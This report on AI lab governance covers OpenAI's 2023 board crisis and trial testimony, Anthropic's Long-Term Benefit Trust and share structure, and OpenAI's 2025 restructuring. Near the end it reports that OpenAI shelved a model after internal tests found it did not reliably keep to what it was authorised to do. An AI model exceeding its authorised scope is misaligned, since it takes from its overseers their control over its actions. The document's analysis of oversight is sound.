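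Murati's position was less clear. She had supplied the screenshots, taken Altman's job and then worked for his return. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, but according to the summary of The Verge's coverage, she privately supported the board's decision at first. She may have wanted the directors to restrain Altman but not fire him, and they may have mistaken this for support for his removal.

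### The terms of Altman's return

Under the agreement that OpenAI announced late on 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman agreed to an investigation into the events. Microsoft received a non-voting board seat shortly afterwards.

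The departing directors had therefore gained something, since Altman had to answer to three people who were not his employees, one of whom had voted to fire him. But Toner and McCauley, the two directors with the closest ties to AI safety, had left, and nobody with a similar background replaced them. The jury in Musk's case also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible directors, so Altman had some say over who would supervise him, even though he was under investigation.

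### The directors' reasons and Altman's answer

Toner testified that there had been "no single cause". Fortune (2026) reported that the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley listed the same two complaints and added that senior managers had brought their own concerns to the board. She described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty.

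A chief executive who repeatedly misleads the board in small ways may be a worse risk than one who does it once over something large, because the directors can no longer rely on anything he tells them. Such a pattern can be a good reason to dismiss him, but it is much harder to explain to outsiders than a single offence. Each incident had an innocent explanation on its own, and the directors could not present the whole series without naming the employees who had complained.

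Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful", Gold and Delouya reported from the trial. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government. Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

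These answers are general denials, and when Molo pressed him, Altman often asked which testimony Molo meant. That is a sensible way to handle a hostile lawyer, but it left the particular incidents mostly unanswered. The four witnesses are also not fully independent, since Sutskever relied on Murati and the directors relied on both. But Murati's evidence about her own dealings with Altman is first-hand, and so is the directors' evidence about what he told the board.

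### Was it a fight over AI safety?

Many people at the time saw the dismissal as a clash between those who wanted to build AI faster and those who feared it, or as a plot by effective altruists. There was some evidence for this. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had served on the board of a charity central to the effective altruism movement. Sutskever was leading the Superalignment team, and Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI down. In the memo, Sutskever had also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy used part of Sutskever's deposition to link Toner, through Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei and Anthropic.

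The votes do not fit a planned takeover by effective altruists. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes needed. Sutskever and D'Angelo were not known as effective altruists, yet Sutskever started the process and D'Angelo probably asked for the evidence. Sutskever had met Toner and McCauley only infrequently in 2023 and had recently been willing to have Toner leave the board. He also opposed the merger with Anthropic, which would have been the obvious goal of a takeover. People planning a takeover would presumably also have lined up a successor.

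No one has produced evidence of a dispute over a particular model or the speed of research. Shear wrote on his first day that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and said he had checked this before taking the job. He might have been trying to calm the staff, but the investigators later reached the same conclusion.

Concern about safety still gave at least some of the directors a reason to insist on honesty. McCauley testified that there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher". On this view, a board that could not trust its chief executive about a chatbot would be helpless when he brought it something dangerous. The directors could think this without disagreeing with Altman about any current product. This is the most plausible reading of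 the evidence, but the trial did little to test it because the judge refused to hear much about AI safety.

### The law firm's review

On 8 December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

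WilmerHale criticised how the directors had removed Altman. They had acted on a shortened timetable without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had believed that dismissing him would ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

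WilmerHale also concluded that the board was within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". Hardly any conduct short of a crime would oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, though it may choose to do so for many lesser reasons, so the second finding was not the acquittal that several headlines took it for. The summary does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The firm found that the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons, which confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them but does not establish whether he had been.

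OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot tell which incidents the lawyers examined or whom they believed. The firm's client was a board that existed because Altman had returned, and a finding that his return was a mistake would have been awkward for that board. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement repeating what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

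On the day it released the summary, OpenAI put Altman back on the board and added three directors who had experience running large organisations but were not known for work on AI safety.

### Who held power

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and kept it throughout the crisis. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors and could have refused to bring Altman back. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reported that Altman, questioned by his own lawyer, pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Altman had earlier said on a podcast that the board's legal ability to fire him had not quite worked "in practice", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

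The attempt failed because the directors controlled OpenAI but could not stop the employees who knew how to build its models from leaving. Those employees could not take the code or the trained models with them, and on their own they would have needed months to raise money and find enough computers. Microsoft removed both obstacles, because it had the computers and a licence covering OpenAI's existing technology. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI under development.

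Microsoft was in a strong position whichever way the dispute ended. Its investment was safe if Altman returned, and otherwise it could hire most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company. Nadella probably preferred Altman's return, because absorbing more than 700 people would have been expensive and slow, and Microsoft's customers were relying on OpenAI's products. He did not need to threaten anyone, because his offer of jobs was enough to make the employees' threat to leave believable.

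Microsoft's offer also undermined Toner's argument that OpenAI's destruction could serve its mission. That might have been true if the research had stopped with the company. But Microsoft was ready to take the staff, who would have gone on building the same kind of systems for shareholders, without a charter or nonprofit board above them. Campbell evidently saw it this way. Because the directors could not keep the work from continuing somewhere with fewer safeguards, threatening to let OpenAI collapse gave them almost no leverage.

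Altman had no formal power after noon on Friday, but he still had the loyalty of many employees and investors, and a skill at negotiation that his critics had complained about. The directors had very few comparable advantages. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the reporting of the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The directors had not secured the support of any important investor, and the two insiders who had supplied the case against him both later signed the letter calling for his return.

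### Choices that might have changed the result

The directors could have checked the memo before they acted. In two or three weeks, a lawyer could probably have interviewed the half-dozen people Sutskever named, and the board would have had several witnesses instead of relying mostly on one. Each interview would have raised the risk that Altman found out, and he might have used the time to fill the vacant board seats. But the directors could have told him they were investigating and refused to appoint anyone until they finished. They had four of the six votes, which was enough to block appointments as long as Sutskever stayed with them.

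The directors could also have waited until after the share sale. By the spring of 2024 many employees would have had their money, and a collapse would have cost them less. But the directors would have had to hold on to four votes and keep the plan secret for three more months, and the memo alone was a serious risk.

Murati was the directors' most important ally. They seem to have assumed that she would help replace Altman because she had complained about him. If she had agreed in advance to stay as chief executive and tell the staff why Altman had to leave, the employees would have heard the case from someone they worked with every day. If she had refused, the directors would have learned before the vote that they had no successor.

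Deciding when to tell Nadella was harder. If the directors had called him a day early, he might have warned Altman or tried to stop them. Calling him an hour before the announcement, naming a credible successor and giving two or three examples of what Altman had done, would have been less risky. It might at least have led him to wait a few days before offering anyone a job.

The directors could still have explained themselves on Friday evening and Saturday, before the staff had organised. By the early hours of Monday they had given Murati detailed reasons, but the employees had heard only the phrase about candour, and Altman's supporters had supplied their own explanation. Publishing examples would have exposed Murati as a source and perhaps invited a lawsuit. The directors might have avoided these risks by showing the evidence privately to a few respected employees, who could then have told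 their colleagues whether the case was serious.

Altman's offer to walk away may have given the board another chance. If he meant it, a joint announcement that he was leaving by agreement and wanted the staff to stay could have ended the revolt. But he made the offer in a private text during a negotiation, and Microsoft gave him a new post within hours, so he probably would not have left quietly.

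By Monday evening the directors could hardly have kept Altman out without losing the company. They could still negotiate the terms of his return, and they secured an investigation but apparently no promise to publish its report. If Altman was confident of the result, his side would have had little reason to refuse such a promise that week.

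## What people concluded from the failure

By the end of November 2023, DeepMind's founders had lost their bid for independence, and the two OpenAI directors with the closest ties to AI safety had lost their seats. People who had backed or watched these efforts disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the profit motive, others blamed poor execution, and DeepMind's founders thought they had trusted legal structures too much. Other critics thought working so closely with the labs had itself been a mistake.

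### Can a company restrain itself?

While the OpenAI crisis was still unfolding, Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, told Semafor that it highlighted "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", meaning those inspired by effective altruism (*The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy*, 2023). He said the world should not rely on such schemes to work as intended.

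Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, argued that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure could become a model for other companies, and they wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. They wanted governments to start building regulation immediately. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman. In a TED talk that year, Toner called for systems for reporting AI incidents and for outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop.

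DeepMind's history fits this explanation well. Google accepted oversight of AGI when the promise required almost nothing of it, but refused to give up control once the technology was valuable. At OpenAI the profit motive had a less direct influence, through Microsoft's offer of jobs and the shares that employees hoped to sell. A charity with no shares and no rich partner would have been much easier for its directors to control.

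Governments are open to the same pressure as boards, since a company that can outlast a handful of directors can also lobby a legislature, and a regulator also needs the company to tell it what is going on. But a regulator can demand documents and punish a company for lying. Unlike a board member at a single lab, it can also apply a rule to every lab in its country at once, so that a careful lab does not lose its place by obeying.

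### A sound plan, badly carried out

Semafor's reporter put much of the blame on the people involved. She wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", and cited an early report that the directors had not thought they needed advice from lawyers or communications professionals before dismissing Altman. *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. On this view, the directors had a good case and enough legal power, but they explained themselves badly and had no allies among the investors or senior staff.

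The same criticism applies to earlier choices. If Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's other early backers had trusted Altman less, they could have asked for independent staff and a written right to information while the lab still needed their money.

DeepMind is the best evidence that poor execution doesn't fully explain the failure. Its founders had senior London barristers, a sympathetic owner in Page and the fame of AlphaGo. They negotiated for years and surprised nobody, yet they failed too. With better execution, OpenAI's directors might have avoided some of their worst mistakes, and perhaps defeat. Still, a safeguard is weak if it works only when a few part-time directors plan a dismissal in secret and carry it out without a mistake.

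### People before structures

Hassabis and Suleyman concluded from Project Mario that a lab's formal structure matters less than who takes part in its decisions. Some investors had always thought so. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among the first to invest in OpenAI's commercial arm, told a conference days before Altman's dismissal that "people get hung up on structure". According to Semafor, Microsoft's president had argued the opposite earlier that month, saying OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than competitors such as Meta.

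Hassabis's own career supports his conclusion, since the 2023 merger gave him more influence over Google's AI than years of negotiating for independence had.

But his career also shows the problem with relying on people. He insisted on a ban on military use in 2014, then helped announce in 2025 that Google was dropping its pledge not to build AI for weapons. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but nobody outside Google could hold him to his earlier position. People also leave, and a legal structure at least settles who will choose their replacements. Page stepped back from Alphabet during the talks, and Suleyman moved to Google and later went to lead AI work at Microsoft.

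The conclusion also suits the two men who reached it, because accepting it means the public must trust them. Musk used a similar argument when he demanded initial control of OpenAI, and his co-founders, who knew him well, did not trust him with it.

### What the strategy did to the movement

Semafor called the OpenAI affair effective altruism's second major crisis in a year, after the fall of Bankman-Fried. It said three of OpenAI's six directors had deep ties to the movement. The evidence for D'Angelo's ties was that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and shared some of the movement's worries about AI. This evidence is weak, but the story that effective altruists had fired Altman spread anyway. OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists, so the label was evidently awkward for the company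 even before he was fired.

The more serious charge is that the AI safety community lost its independence by getting close to the labs. Semafor's reporter argued that talk of catastrophe gave OpenAI "a layer of public relations cover" and let its own researchers help decide which risks people discussed. The community had little contact with older groups that worked on bias and privacy. She cited an ethnographic study by researchers at UCLA and Princeton, who found that many of the community's policy proposals would in effect let the industry keep regulating itself.

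If the people who feared AI most were slow to demand binding rules because their friends and former colleagues worked at the labs, the harm could outweigh anything a board seat achieved. It is hard to show that this happened. Musk called for regulation in 2017, while he was still on OpenAI's board. The Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the friendly meetings in Puerto Rico and Asilomar, campaigned for a pause eight months before Altman's dismissal. Much of the damage to effective altruism's reputation came from Bankman-Fried's fraud, which had little to do with seeking influence at AI labs.

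### How Anthropic's trust appoints directors

Anthropic's founders were working on a different way to protect a lab's mission well before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. They wrote an early version into the terms of their first large investment round in 2021 and published the design in September 2023.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect or sue the directors, so the directors have good reason to put profit first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the remedy as a new kind of stockholder. Five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold Class T stock, a special class that lets them elect and remove some of the directors.

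In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain the mechanism, which they helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic chose the first trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps, which gives them time to object but no power to veto.

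Anthropic announced that directors appointed by its trustees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees still cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace them with people who would.

Under the 2023 rules, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and so had not shown that the trustees could do anything its stockholders disliked. The post's lesson from OpenAI was that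 power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper.

### Who can overrule the Trust now

Outsiders learned much more when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, confirms that the Trust elects a majority of the board. It also describes a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. The seven founders hold this share through a company in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If that company decides by simple majority, four founders can outvote all the public shareholders on these matters.

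The division of seats further strengthens the founders. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of other press reports, describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If this summary is right and the board splits between the two groups of three, the trustees can win only with the vote of a director acceptable to the founders. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but they exempt Anthropic because the Trust controls most of the board.

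Anthropic's employees get a further class of shares that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board with the support of nearly all his staff, who threatened to resign. Anthropic's staff would not need to make that threat, because they could vote. This could be a good arrangement if the staff care more about safety than the trustees do, but Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's in 2023, have a great deal of money at stake.

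Each founder held roughly 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $27 billion at the price at which trading opened in November. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with more than $5 billion from these shares.

The trustees have also changed. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first five, and he left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, whose national security experience Anthropic stressed when announcing his appointment, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Well-connected trustees may be better at winning a public fight than OpenAI's directors were, but they are less likely to notice on their own that a model is dangerous.

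### OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. Former employees and legal scholars campaigned against the plan. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025 turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also got the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

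Whether the foundation gained financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. On Levine's estimate of the old caps, the foundation does better with its 26 per cent stake if the total payout is below about $370 billion and worse if it is higher, leaving aside the extra shares and any later dilution. It would receive $52 billion of a $200 billion payout, compared with about $4 billion under the caps. Of a $1 trillion payout, it would receive $260 billion, compared with about $728 billion under the caps.

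Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for not opposing the deal. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation and can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Jennings must also get notice of major changes in governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

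These conditions address Toner and McCauley's criticism better than anything OpenAI had offered voluntarily, because a public official can go to court over them. But the official must still discover a problem and be willing to sue one of the state's most valuable companies. The foundation's board also overlaps heavily with the company's. At the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Jennings required that, within a year, at least two directors sit only on the foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards would have to judge their own work before they used the foundation's power to replace the company's leadership.

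### Information, money and staff

OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use without reliable information, people who can investigate, and some influence over employees. Newer governance designs address these problems unevenly.

| | OpenAI, 2019 design | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the company | The nonprofit's board controls it directly | The foundation appoints and removes the directors | The trustees elect most of the directors |
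| Information | Mostly what the chief executive passes on | The safety committee's chair attends board meetings and sees directors' papers | The trustees can request information, with exceptions, and get notice of major steps |
| Financial interest | About 2 per cent, plus everything above investors' caps | 26 per cent, plus possible extra shares | None |
| Staff to investigate | Hardly any | The foundation can call on company employees | The trustees can request company resources |

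Both newer designs give overseers more information than the 2019 design, under which the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Kolter, a machine learning professor, should be able to follow technical discussions that a director without his background might not. But he will mostly see what managers choose to show the board. Anthropic's trustees can ask for more, but they need to know what to ask for. Having their own investigators would help them work that out, but neither design gave overseers such a team. Nadella knew of no full-time employee at OpenAI's nonprofit before March 2026, five months after it became one of the world's richest foundations.

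The foundation's wealth also gives it a reason to hesitate before halting a model. If doing so knocked 10 per cent off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing when the share price falls, which makes them more independent but also leaves them with no money to offer or withhold.

Neither design prevents employees from leaving for a competitor, which was the decisive threat in 2023. Directors would still find it very hard to carry out a decision that most of the staff opposed. Legal documents can't create support among senior researchers, but overseers at both companies might reduce this danger by building that support long before they need it.

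### Pledges and a shelved model in 2026

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He argued that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate their pace, and governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever others did, and within days Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

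Supporters of the inside strategy could be pleased with this. Amodei had come up through the AI safety community, had used its money to start a lab, and could now get his largest rival to match a safety commitment in less than a week. Outside evaluators are also much closer than a friendly director to what Toner asked for in 2024, because they can examine a model without relying on the chief executive's account of it. How much they achieve will depend on whether they can test the final version, publish their findings and delay a launch. The outside group that tested GPT-4 in 2023 could not test the final model before its release and had no power to delay the launch.

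The pledge was also the part of Amodei's proposal that required the least sacrifice. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Amodei sounded firmer on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what the company will do, since investors can sue over a misleading one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public good becomes costly, Head Topics reported.

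On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it is better evidence of restraint than a pledge, because OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell. The decision also suggests that testing by a lab's own staff can still change a major decision, even after the departures of 2024.

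But customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions either, and even a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have held it back to avoid lawsuits. According to Moran, advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Who made the decision also matters. If Kolter's committee used its power over releases, the 2025 conditions worked as Jennings intended, but if Altman and his executives decided, the outcome depended on their judgement, much as it had under the 2019 design.

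The comparison with GPT-4 is also less favorable to OpenAI than it seems, because the reasons for delay were different. In 2023, forecasters told OpenAI that waiting another six months would make the race between labs less intense, but it launched GPT-4 anyway. In 2026, it held back a model that was itself faulty. OpenAI could do that and still refuse to delay a sound model to slow its competitors, which is what many of the people who sought influence there had most wanted.
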